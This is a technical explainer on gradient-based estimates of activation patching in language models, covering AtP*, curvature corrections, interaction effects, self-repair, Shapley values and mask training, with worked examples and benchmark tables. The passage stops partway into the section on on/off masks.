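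GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to four forward passes, 30,000 times fewer.

According to the guide *how to use and interpret activation patching*, most patching effects are linear and additive when measured in logits, which gives some reason to expect a linear estimate to work. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of heads but bad for the first feed-forward layer and for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

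Normalisation explains much of the estimate's failure on the residual stream. Suppose the state is (5, 0) on one run and (0, 5) on the other, and the model scales it to length 1 before reading the first number as a logit. Replacing the first state with the second changes the logit from 1 to 0. But both derivatives are zero at (5, 0), because lengthening the state has no effect after scaling and turning it slightly barely changes the first number. The estimate from (5, 0) is therefore 0, while the estimate from (0, 5) happens to be exactly right. A single head's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so replacing it hardly changes the state's length or direction.

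For still smaller units, the estimates can be almost perfect. Zhang and Wang compared them with true effects for about 2,500 learned features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small. The correlation was 0.9999 at one layer and 0.9996 at the other.

### When both ends are flat

A head gives every position a key and every reading position a query, and the match between the two determines how much attention the position gets. If only one key changes, as Kramár and colleagues point out, the attention weight is a sigmoid of its matching score. Suppose switching the key from its corrupted to its clean value raises this score from −5 to 5 relative to the other positions. The attention weight is then

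f(m) = sigmoid(10m − 5) = 1/(1 + e^(5 − 10m))

| Estimate of the change from m = 0 to m = 1 | Value |
|---|---|
| Gradient at either end | 0.07 |
| Average of the gradients at the two ends | 0.07 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 2.50 |
| Average of gradients at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.99 |
| True change | 0.99 |

The trapezoid rule does not help here, because the curve is equally flat at both ends. The curve is steep at the midpoint, so the gradient there overestimates the change by a factor of 2.5.

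Tanyel and Ayvaz, who study methods that learn which part of a state to patch, also take the gradient at the midpoint between the states from the two runs. For small changes, this gives a third-order error, which is smaller than the second-order error at the starting point (the base point). The sigmoid example shows that this advantage may not hold for large changes. The midpoint also requires a new forward pass for each state, while a single run gives the base-point gradients for all states.

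The gradient can also be too large at the ends. GPT-2 small has backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. Nanda observed that their nonlinear responses can be large partway between the corrupted and clean values but cancel over the full step. The gradient then makes a head look important even though patching it changes little.

### The two corrections in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues correct the error from saturated attention by inserting the new query or key, recalculating the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Suppose the weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, as in the sigmoid example, and the loss has a slope of −0.5 with respect to it. The corrected estimate is that the loss rises by 0.49, whereas the ordinary estimate is 0.03. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

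The second failure occurs when a unit's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A unit affects the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers that use its output. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small.

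GradDrop, their correction for this, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers, because the pass that blocks the unit's own layer always gives 0. In a ten-layer model where the indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and the other eight passes give 0.01 each. The sum is 1.08, and dividing by nine gives a score of 0.12. With 36 layers, the score would be 0.04. GradDrop can therefore move an overlooked unit up the ranking, but its score doesn't reliably estimate the effect's size and has no sign.

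Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons in Pythia-12B whose low scores GradDrop corrected. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its low score, different indirect effects must have cancelled each other.

AtP* combines both corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched units in descending order of estimated effect and counted how many forward passes it took to find those with the largest true effects. An important unit with a low estimate comes late in this order, so a false negative can add many forward passes to the count, while a false positive adds only one.

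"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" found that AtP* did better than ordinary attribution patching, which beat every other method tested, including patching random groups of units. Most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the attention weights. Cancellation varied with the prompt, so GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many prompt pairs. The paper recommends ordinary attribution patching for neurons when averaging over many prompts.

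The AtP* paper checks for remaining false negatives by patching random subsets of the low-ranked units and calculating an upper confidence bound on the largest effect that AtP* might have missed. However, it evaluates only the ranking and states that it presents no evidence on how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones.

### The curvature correction, step by step

Zhang and Wang measured the sizes. Let M be the output measure, a the unit's current output and δ the change that patching makes to it. Attribution patching estimates the effect as ∇M·δ, and the error is

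true effect − estimate = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of M with respect to the numbers in a. The product δᵀHδ is the second derivative of M with respect to the unit's mask. One can calculate it without building the whole table:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient of M with respect to a, keeping a record of the gradient calculation so that it can itself be differentiated.
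2. Multiply the gradient by δ and add up the products. This gives the ordinary estimate.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to a while holding δ fixed. The result is Hδ, a Hessian-vector product.
4. Multiply Hδ by δ, add up the products, halve the result and add it to the ordinary estimate.

For a head that outputs 64 numbers, Hδ has 64 entries and H has 4,096. The reliability score is the half-curvature from step 4 divided by the size of the ordinary estimate. For the sigmoid, starting at m = 1, the score is 4.9, which correctly shows that the estimate is useless. The correction increases the estimated change from 0.07 to 0.39, still far from the true change of 0.99.

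The remainder is at most L₃·‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how fast the curvature changes along the path. Zhang and Wang reduce this error by splitting the patch into K equal steps and recalculating the gradient and curvature at the start of each, which divides the bound by K². Five steps give 0.99 for the sigmoid. When they estimated L₃ from three points on each path, the bound held for 82% of the cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. With the true L₃ it would hold in every case, but three points can miss where the curvature changes fastest and so underestimate L₃.

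The correction saves computation only if many units share it. Finding one unit's exact effect by patching takes one forward pass, while a Hessian-vector product for that unit alone takes a backward pass, which usually requires more computation. The five-step version also needs a forward pass for each intermediate value, and one more pass at the end of the path would give the true effect.

Zhang and Wang describe a shared calculation that covers all units with two backward passes per prompt. It multiplies H by all the units' changes at once, so each unit's correction also includes its interactions with the others. For the earlier loss −m₁·m₂ with both units on, removing one unit raises the loss by 1. The ordinary gradient gives this value, but the shared correction reduces the estimate to 0.5. Giving each unit's δ a random sign and averaging over many repetitions would remove the interaction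 terms, but every repetition needs another backward pass. Zhang and Wang state the amount of computation per head in some places and per prompt in others, and it is unclear which version produced their main results.

### Errors on the strongest components

The next table shows the mean absolute error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks are IOI, Greater-Than (where the model should complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732 with a later year), and factual completion. Effects are measured on the log-probability of the correct next token. "Integrated gradients" here means moving one head's mask at a time and averaging the gradient over ten points. Dashes mark missing results.

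| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction step | Five correction steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
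| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

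The gradient alone gives errors of 7% to 69%. One correction step reduces the error in 13 of the 14 cases but more than doubles it for Pythia-410M on IOI, from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to an unusually large δ. A sigmoid with a different starting point shows how such an overshoot happens. If f(m) = sigmoid(10m − 9), switching the unit off lowers the output by 0.73, but the gradient at 1 predicts a fall of 1.97. The curve bends sharply there, and extending this curvature over the whole path raises the prediction to 6.51. Five steps give 0.80.

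The factual tasks have a large error that curvature probably doesn't explain. The integral of the gradient along one head's path equals that head's patching effect, so the error of integrated gradients should approach zero as points are added. With ten points, it is still 64% for Pythia-410M. Ten points may be too few for a very steep path, but on IOI the same model still had an error of 18% with 35 points. Some of the reported error must have another source, such as a mismatch between the run that supplies the gradient and the run that supplies the true effect. Zhang and Wang describe the starting value as corrupted in one place and clean in another.

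Most heads are easier to estimate than the top five. On the factual prompts, the median relative error over all heads was 4% to 7% in four models, and one correction step reduced it by 72% to 90%. The error also depends on the baseline. For GPT-2 on IOI, the median error was 13% with a baseline of zero and 5% with a baseline from another prompt. For Pythia-410M, it was 9% with zero and 13% with the other prompt.

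For neurons in Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% with the mask before the activation function and 4% with the mask after it. Patching has the same true effect in both places, so most of the error with the mask before the activation function must come from that function. Kramár and colleagues place the mask after the activation function because the loss is then more linear in the mask.

This contradicts Zhang and Wang's conclusion that later layers cause most of the error, at least for neurons. As evidence, they report that a correction based on the activation function's curvature performed very badly. But the correction they describe, ½·f″(z)·δ², omits the slope of the output measure with respect to the neuron's output, so it has the wrong scale and can have the wrong sign. The conclusion holds for attention heads, which have no such activation function between the patched output and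 the rest of the model.

### Head L4H11 and the reliability score

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11) belongs to the known circuit for the IOI task. On 50 IOI prompts, its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. The gradient estimate was 0.174, less than a quarter of the true effect, and ranked the head 27th. A circuit of the 20 heads ranked highest by this estimate would have left it out. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest for flagging an estimate.

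The correction hardly changed the overall ranking. Kendall's rank correlation with the true order went from 0.568 to 0.567, but the number of correct heads in the top 20 rose from 19 to 20. On the Greater-Than task, five correction steps raised the average overlap between the estimated and true top five from 70% to 83%.

The reliability score is more dependable when it passes an estimate than when it flags one. In a test on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of them. The flagged components included 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. These figures imply that about 16% of all components had such errors, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

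Zhang and Wang recommend calculating the score for every component and correcting only those it flags. They report that a threshold of 0.1 keeps 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the score contains the half-curvature, so calculating it already gives the one-step correction, which then only needs to be added. Selecting components can save computation for the multi-step correction, or if the score is replaced by a test that needs less computation.

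### Moving one mask or all of them

Integrated gradients is accurate for single units but takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so averaging over ten points for each head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes. Running integrated gradients on one head at a time is therefore useful for checking an approximation but not for replacing activation patching.

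Hanna and colleagues avoid this extra computation with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They blend the two prompts' token embeddings (the lists of numbers the model receives for each token) and run the whole model on each blend. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives a unit's score as the difference between its outputs on the two prompts, multiplied by the average gradient over the blends. Each blend needs one forward and one backward pass, however many units the model has.

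EAP-IG helps when the gradient on the clean prompt is misleadingly small. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), this happens when the measure is locally flat at the clean input, so a single gradient underestimates even a causally important edge. In the extreme case, where the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output, the gradient on the clean run is always zero. The gradient is generally nonzero on a blended input, so Hanna and colleagues can use the divergence as their measure.

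Like AutoCircuit's averaged scores, EAP-IG scores come from moving all units together, so they don't give the effect of switching one unit while the others stay fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that assign credit to input features, lists the path among the choices that define an attribution.

Blending the inputs adds a second error, because a unit's output may not change linearly with its input. Suppose the input z goes from 0 to 1, the model's only unit outputs z², and the output measure is the square of the unit's output. The measure's slope with respect to the unit's output is 2z², which averages 2/3 over the blends. The unit's output changes by 1, so its score is 2/3, even though the unit produces the whole change of 1 in the measure. Moving the unit's mask from 0 to 1 gives an average slope of 1, which matches the true effect.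 AutoCircuit moves the masks rather than the inputs, so it avoids this error.

### Better single effects and better circuits

GIM, a method for interpreting language models, changes the backward pass through attention. When one position loses attention weight, others gain it and may make up for the loss. GIM removes this compensation from the gradient.

Zhang and Wang compared several corrections on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M. The median error over attention heads was 4.4% for the ordinary gradient, 2.9% for their own implementation of AtP*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for one curvature correction. But on the five strongest components, GIM was significantly worse than the ordinary gradient in 12 of 13 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B on factual prompts, GIM's overlap with the true top five was 24%, compared with 46% for the ordinary gradient. One possible reason is that the model does compensate when someone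 patches a head, so a gradient that leaves out this compensation can exaggerate the head's effect.

GIM serves a different purpose, selecting edges that together reproduce the model's behaviour. Zhang and Wang report that relevance patching (RelP), which treats attention patterns and normalisation scales as constants, also improves the faithfulness of circuits, but they did not include it in their comparison of single effects.

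The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) scores circuits in two ways. CPR, the performance score, is the average share of the full model's performance that circuits of different sizes recover when edges are ranked by signed effect. Higher is better, and a value above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model on average. CMD, the distance score, measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's when edges are ranked by absolute effect, and lower is better. Each cell in the next table gives CPR, then CMD. Zhang and Wang calculated both curvature corrections separately for each edge. MCQA and ARC-Easy are multiple-choice question sets.

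| Model and task | Gradient only | EAP-IG | One correction step | Five correction steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.11 / 0.025 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.57 / 0.018 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 0.95 / 0.060 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 1.35 / 0.051 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
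| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.80 / 0.092 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.76 / 0.024 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

EAP-IG has a better performance score than the ordinary gradient in all six cases, but a worse distance score in all three Gemma cases. The five-step correction beats EAP-IG and the ordinary gradient on both scores in every case except Gemma-2-2B on IOI, where EAP-IG recovers the most performance and the ordinary gradient stays closest to the full model.

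## What changes when many units are switched together?

Pruning a network or reducing it to a circuit switches off many units at once, but each mask gradient estimates the effect of switching only one. Adding up these estimates can give the wrong total because each estimate may be inaccurate, and because even the exact effects of single switches may not sum to their combined effect.

Both errors appear in the earlier two-class classifier if it has two identical units. The correct class's logit is −4 with both units off, and each unit raises it by 3, so it is −1 with one on and 2 with both on.

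| Estimate of the rise in loss from switching both off | Value |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two gradient estimates | 0.72 |
| Sum of the two exact single removals | 2.37 |
| Actual rise | 3.89 |

Curvature corrections and integrated gradients can raise the gradient estimate from 0.72 to 2.37, the sum of the two units' separate effects. They can't account for the rest of the 3.89 increase in loss when both units are removed, because removing one unit changes the effect of removing the other. The first removal raises the loss by 1.19, and the second raises it by another 2.70.

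### Both needed, or either enough

Two small examples isolate this second error. The first is the earlier loss −m₁·m₂, which falls only if both units are on. The second is the loss −[1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)], which falls if either unit is on. Both losses are linear in each mask separately, so each gradient equals the exact effect of switching that unit with the other mask held fixed.

| | Gradient for each unit, both on | Gradient for each unit, both off | Effect of switching both on |
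|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Gradients taken with every unit on detect the units that need each other, but they sum to −2, which is twice the joint effect. They don't detect interchangeable units at all. Gradients taken with every unit off detect the interchangeable units but not the ones that need each other.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these patterns AND and OR gates, and use ADDER for contributions that sum. They show that gradient scores from the clean run miss every edge of an OR gate. A greedy search, which tests edges one by one and permanently removes those that seem not to matter, keeps one edge of the gate. Removing the first edge makes the second essential, so which one survives depends on the search order.

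Chen and colleagues looked for all three patterns in GPT-2 small by selecting edges twice, once by corrupting parts of the clean run and once by restoring parts of the corrupted run. They classed edges that appeared only in the first selection as AND, those only in the second as OR, and those in both as ADDER. They then removed one or two edges leading into the same unit. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges changed it much more than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but the definition of OR almost guarantees this, since corrupting parts of the clean run had not selected those edges.

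On the IOI task, AND gates typically joined heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. Removing circuits that combined the two selections damaged the model more than removing equally large circuits selected from the clean run alone, and the difference was largest for gradient scores. But both kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so testing only faithfulness would not reveal that the clean-run circuits lack the replacements.

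### Cross-curvature

Cross-curvature is the second derivative ∂²L/∂m₁∂m₂, the rate at which one unit's mask gradient changes as another unit's mask moves. Its average over all values of the two masks between 0 and 1 is their interaction:

I = L(on, on) − L(on, off) − L(off, on) + L(off, off)

Rearranging gives the exact rise in loss from removing both units:

rise for both = rise for unit 1 + rise for unit 2 + I

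The interaction is −1 if both units are needed and +1 if either one is enough. For the two identical units in the classifier, it is 1.52, the difference between the effect of removing both and the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

If the logits are linear in the masks and the loss is cross-entropy, the cross-curvature has a simple form. Write d_k and e_k for the two units' pushes on class k. Differentiating the earlier formula for the mask gradient with respect to the other unit's mask gives

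∂²L/∂m₁∂m₂ = Σ p_k·d_k·e_k − (Σ p_k·d_k)(Σ p_k·e_k)

This is the covariance of the two pushes under the network's own probabilities. With two classes, it is positive if both units push towards the same class, which makes them partial substitutes, and negative if they push in opposite directions. Suppose the logit is 2 with both units on, with one unit contributing +3 and the other −3. Removing the +3 unit alone raises the loss by 1.19, and removing the −3 unit alone lowers it by 0.12. These changes add up to a rise of 1.07, but removing both units leaves the loss unchanged.

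One more backward pass through a unit's mask gradient gives its cross-curvature (mixed second derivative) with every other unit. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, 144 such passes cover all 10,296 pairs, but the values hold only at the current mask setting and leave out interactions among three or more units. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of patching a set of units is the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. The 26 heads of the known IOI circuit have about 67 million such interaction terms.

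They also derive what determines the interaction between a unit and everything that bypasses it:

interaction = δᵀ·H̄·β

Here δ is the change in the unit's output between the two prompts, β is the change in the signal that bypasses the unit, and H̄ is the average Hessian of the output measure over the states that the four runs span. The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts produce similar internal states, and zero when the later layers respond linearly.

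### Attention heads in two backgrounds

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each attention head's effect twice, by corrupting it in the clean run and by restoring it in the corrupted run. They used exact patching, so gradient error can't explain any disagreement between the two rankings of heads. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ in a single word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it contained no repeated name. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for that second version of IOI fell to 0.15.

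Each background makes different heads of the IOI circuit look less important than they are. Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the correct name to the output, raises the logit difference by 2.58 when restored in the corrupted run, more than any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.29, ranking it 12th. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 in the clean run, but only one of them does in the corrupted run. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads gives the later heads too little of the signal they depend on.

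Interactions between groups can be as large as the groups' separate effects. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. These effects sum to 6.2, but ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by only 3.68, an interaction of −2.52. Ablating the other 118 heads therefore lowered the logit difference in the intact model but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit heads were already ablated.

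Interactions between components are rare in networks compiled from programs. Tracr, a tool that turns small programs into transformer weights, stores each program variable separately. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between a component and the rest of the network. A method's success on such programs is therefore weak evidence that it handles interactions well in trained models.

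### Self-repair

Later layers in a language model often make up for part of what a removed unit did, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied it in a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured each later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer. When they replaced the output of an attention layer in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

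Part of this repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally make the preferred answer less likely, but now did so less strongly. Dropout did not cause the repair, because the model was trained without it.

Repair is less regular for single heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced heads one at a time on a million tokens of general text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. Some of it came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so this step divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains.

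Two kinds of repair can look identical when only one unit is removed. Suppose a main unit adds 1 to the correct answer's logit. In the erasure case, a later unit cancels 70% of the main unit's contribution, so the logit is m₁ − 0.7·m₁·m₂. In the backup case, the later unit supplies 70% of any missing part of that contribution, so the logit is m₁ + 0.7·(1 − m₁)·m₂. If the later unit supplied 100% of the missing part, the backup case would be the either-suffices example.

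| Removed | Change in logit, erasure | Change in logit, backup |
|---|---|---|
| Main unit | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Later unit | +0.7 | 0 |
| Both | −0.3 | −1 |

The gradient at 1 correctly predicts the change of 0.3 for the main unit in both cases. The backward pass runs through the later unit, so the gradient includes that unit's response. Self-repair therefore doesn't make this gradient wrong, although 0.3 understates what the main unit contributes directly. In the backup case, the gradients also fail to predict the drop of 1 from removing both units.

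GPT-2 small contains both patterns. Its three name mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and two other heads work against that name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that these two account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 2 in layer 10, a known backup head, contributes 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the name movers are ablated. But three other known backup heads barely responded, so a low single score is not enough to identify a backup.

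The gradient at m₁ = 1 fails if the later backup unit responds only once the main unit's mask falls below some threshold. Suppose the backup adds ReLU(0.7 − 1.4·m₁) to the output, which is zero until m₁ falls below one half. The gradient at 1 then predicts that removing the main unit lowers the output by 1, but the true drop is 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu tested whether the response is gradual or has a threshold in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). They used four language models that judge statements true or false. In each model, they moved one or two key neurons in steps from their normal values to their values on a matching statement of the opposite kind, which is equivalent to lowering a presence mask from 1 to 0. At each step they measured the contributions of later directions, such as single neurons, to the verdict.

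Of the 81 directions that the key neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably. Of these, 52 had contributions that moved against the key neurons' signal, and 16 had contributions that moved with it. Straight lines fitted at mask values of 0, 0.5 and 1 predicted the responses at 0.25 and 0.75 well, with out-of-sample R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across the four models (1 would be perfect). If compensation is usually this close to linear, the gradient at 1 includes most of it.

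That conclusion rests on one task and on directions that Ahmad and colleagues chose because those directions write words for truth or falsity. It also applies only to the path they tested. Zeroing a neuron puts it at a different point on the scale for each pair of statements, and the response levels off beyond the opposite-class value.

### Random masks and fractional masks

All these effects depend on the background, so one option is to average over many backgrounds. Let each unit i be fully on with probability p_i and fully off otherwise, independently of the others, and let F(p) be the average loss over such random masks. Splitting the average by the state of unit i gives

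F(p) = p_i·(average loss with i on) + (1 − p_i)·(average loss with i off)

Neither average depends on p_i, because both concern only the states of the other units. Differentiating therefore gives

∂F/∂p_i = (average loss with i on) − (average loss with i off)

The derivative is the average effect of switching unit i over random backgrounds. If every other unit's probability is 0 or 1, only one background is possible, and the derivative is the exact switching effect there.

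Feeding fractional masks into the network gives a different function from averaging the loss over random on/off masks. In the example with one unit that raises the logit from −1 to 2, a mask of 0.5 runs the unit at half strength, and the loss is 0.474. With a presence probability of 0.5, the loss is 1.313 when the unit is off and 0.127 when it is on, for an average of 0.720. The two functions agree when the mask and the probability are both 0 or both 1, but their slopes differ. The slope for the fractional mask is −2.19 at 0 and −0.36 at 1, while the slope for the random mask is −1.19 everywhere. The two functions agree everywhere only if the loss is linear in each mask separately, as in the examples with two interacting units.

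Random masks remove the error from curvature in a single mask, but not the error from adding up the effects of individual units. If both units are needed and both probabilities are 1, each derivative is −1, so their sum still counts the joint effect twice. The exact derivative also requires running the model with the unit on and then off, because backpropagation through a randomly drawn mask only gives the slope at 0 or 1. Training methods based on random masks therefore need special estimators.

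### Banzhaf and Shapley values

Game theorists call the same function Owen's multilinear extension and use it to divide a group's payoff among its members. Setting every probability to one half and taking ∂F/∂p_i gives the Banzhaf value, which weights every background equally. Setting every probability to a common value p and averaging ∂F/∂p_i over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. Here F measures loss instead of payoff, so a negative value means that the unit helps.

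The Shapley value of unit i is also the average effect of adding it when the units arrive in random order. With n units, a particular background with k other units on has probability p^k·(1 − p)^(n−1−k). Averaging this over p gives k!·(n − 1 − k)!/n!, which is the share of all orderings in which exactly those k units come before unit i.

Shapley values always sum to the loss with every unit on minus the loss with every unit off. This is because F changes with p at a rate equal to the sum of the units' derivatives, so the averages of those derivatives over p from 0 to 1 sum to the total change in F. Banzhaf values need not sum to this difference. For example, if the loss falls by 1 only when three units are all on, each unit has a Shapley value of −1/3. Each has a Banzhaf value of −1/4, because the other two units are both on in a quarter of the backgrounds, so the Banzhaf values sum to −3/4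 instead of −1.

For two units, both values are −1/2 whether both units are needed or either one suffices. The values give each unit a fair share but don't show whether it can be removed safely. Averaging can also hide effects of opposite sign, as the measurements on GPT-2 small show. If the 26 circuit heads are treated as one unit and the other 118 heads as another, and each group's effect is averaged over the two states of the other, their contributions to the logit difference are about 3.5 and 0.18. The second number is small because the 118 heads contribute 1.44 when the circuit is present and −1.08 when it is absent.

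Computing exact values takes one run for every possible mask. That is about a million runs for 20 neurons and 2·10⁴³ for 144 heads, so all but small networks require sampling. For Shapley values, adding 144 heads one by one in a random order takes 145 runs and gives one sampled effect per head. If a head's effect varies between orderings by ten times the acceptable error, the estimate requires 100 orderings, or 14,500 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

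Each random mask can be used to estimate the Banzhaf values of all the units. A unit's estimate is the average loss with the unit on minus the average loss with it off, and its standard error is about 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss over masks and N is the number of masks. In the 20-neuron network, where flipping five or six neurons made the log loss unpredictable from its starting value, σ was 0.55. With 1,000 masks, the standard error for one neuron's effect on the log loss is 0.035, which is more than half the size of the average effect, −0.065.

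Averaging each neuron's gradients at 0 and 1 over the same 1,000 masks reduces the standard error to about 0.012, assuming one neuron's gradients vary as much as the pooled ones. Reaching that precision from the losses alone would take about nine times as many masks. But the averaged gradients have the trapezoid rule's error, which more masks cannot remove.

### A distribution over whole masks

*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) keeps a distribution over complete masks instead of reducing the backgrounds to one average per unit. Each mask's weight is a/(1 − a), where a is the network's accuracy score under that mask, so a mask that scores 95% gets a weight of 19 and one that scores 50% gets 1. A unit that is on in nearly all the high-weight masks is necessary, one that is off in nearly all of them is harmful,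 and one that is on in half of them is irrelevant.

This distribution can distinguish cases that have the same Shapley and Banzhaf values. Suppose two units can raise a score from 50% to 95%. If both must be on, the four masks have weights 19, 1, 1 and 1, and each unit is on with probability 91%. If either one is enough, the weights are 19, 19, 19 and 1, and the probability is 66%.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to a small network that predicts features of 350 animals. They masked the 24 units that encode which of 36 classes of features to predict. Knowing the state of one unit in a successful mask reduced the uncertainty about the task by about 4.2%, while knowing the whole mask reduced it by 82.6%. This contrast doesn't require strong interactions between units, because 24 separate contributions of 4.2% would add up to about 100%. Dependence between units was also low when measured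 directly, as the masks had on average only 4.6% less entropy, a measure of variety, than they would if the units were independent.

The exact distribution covers 16.8 million masks for each task and took nearly 100 GPU-hours to compute. Each additional unit doubles the number of masks. A second network that learned to propose masks in proportion to their weights needed about 1% of the computation and reproduced the distribution closely, with small but statistically significant differences. Nam and colleagues tested this approximation only on this one small model, and they expect it to become harder as the number of units grows.

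## Does training the masks by gradient descent give better answers?

Weighing every possible mask for 24 units took nearly 100 GPU-hours in Nam and colleagues' experiment. Gradient descent looks for one good mask instead. It computes the mask gradients, moves every mask a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and computes the gradients again at the new setting. Training usually minimises

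task loss + λ · (number of units kept)

where λ is a price per unit. At this price, keeping a unit pays only if removing it would raise the task loss by more than λ. When training ends, rounding the masks to 0 or 1 gives the final selection.

Repeated updates can help when units are redundant. In the earlier example where either of two units suffices, the loss is −[1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)]. With both units on, both gradients are zero, so a one-off ranking would remove both and raise the loss from −1 to 0. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, both masks begin to fall, and the gradient for unit 1 becomes −(1 − m₂) + 0.1. The masks have an unstable equilibrium at 0.9. If m₂ is slightly above 0.9, m₁ falls, which makes unit 2 more useful and pushes m₂ up. Training ends with one unit on and the other off, which is the best solution at that penalty. Which unit stays on depends on tiny differences in the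 starting values.

The starting values can also decide whether training finds two units that need each other. For the loss −m₁·m₂, the gradient for each unit's mask is 0.1 minus the other unit's mask. If both masks start below 0.1, both go to 0, even though keeping both units would lower the total by 0.8.

### Gradients through an on/off choice

A mask that is strictly on or off has no useful gradient. Suppose a unit is on when a trainable score is positive and off otherwise. Changing the score slightly almost never changes the mask, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is zero.

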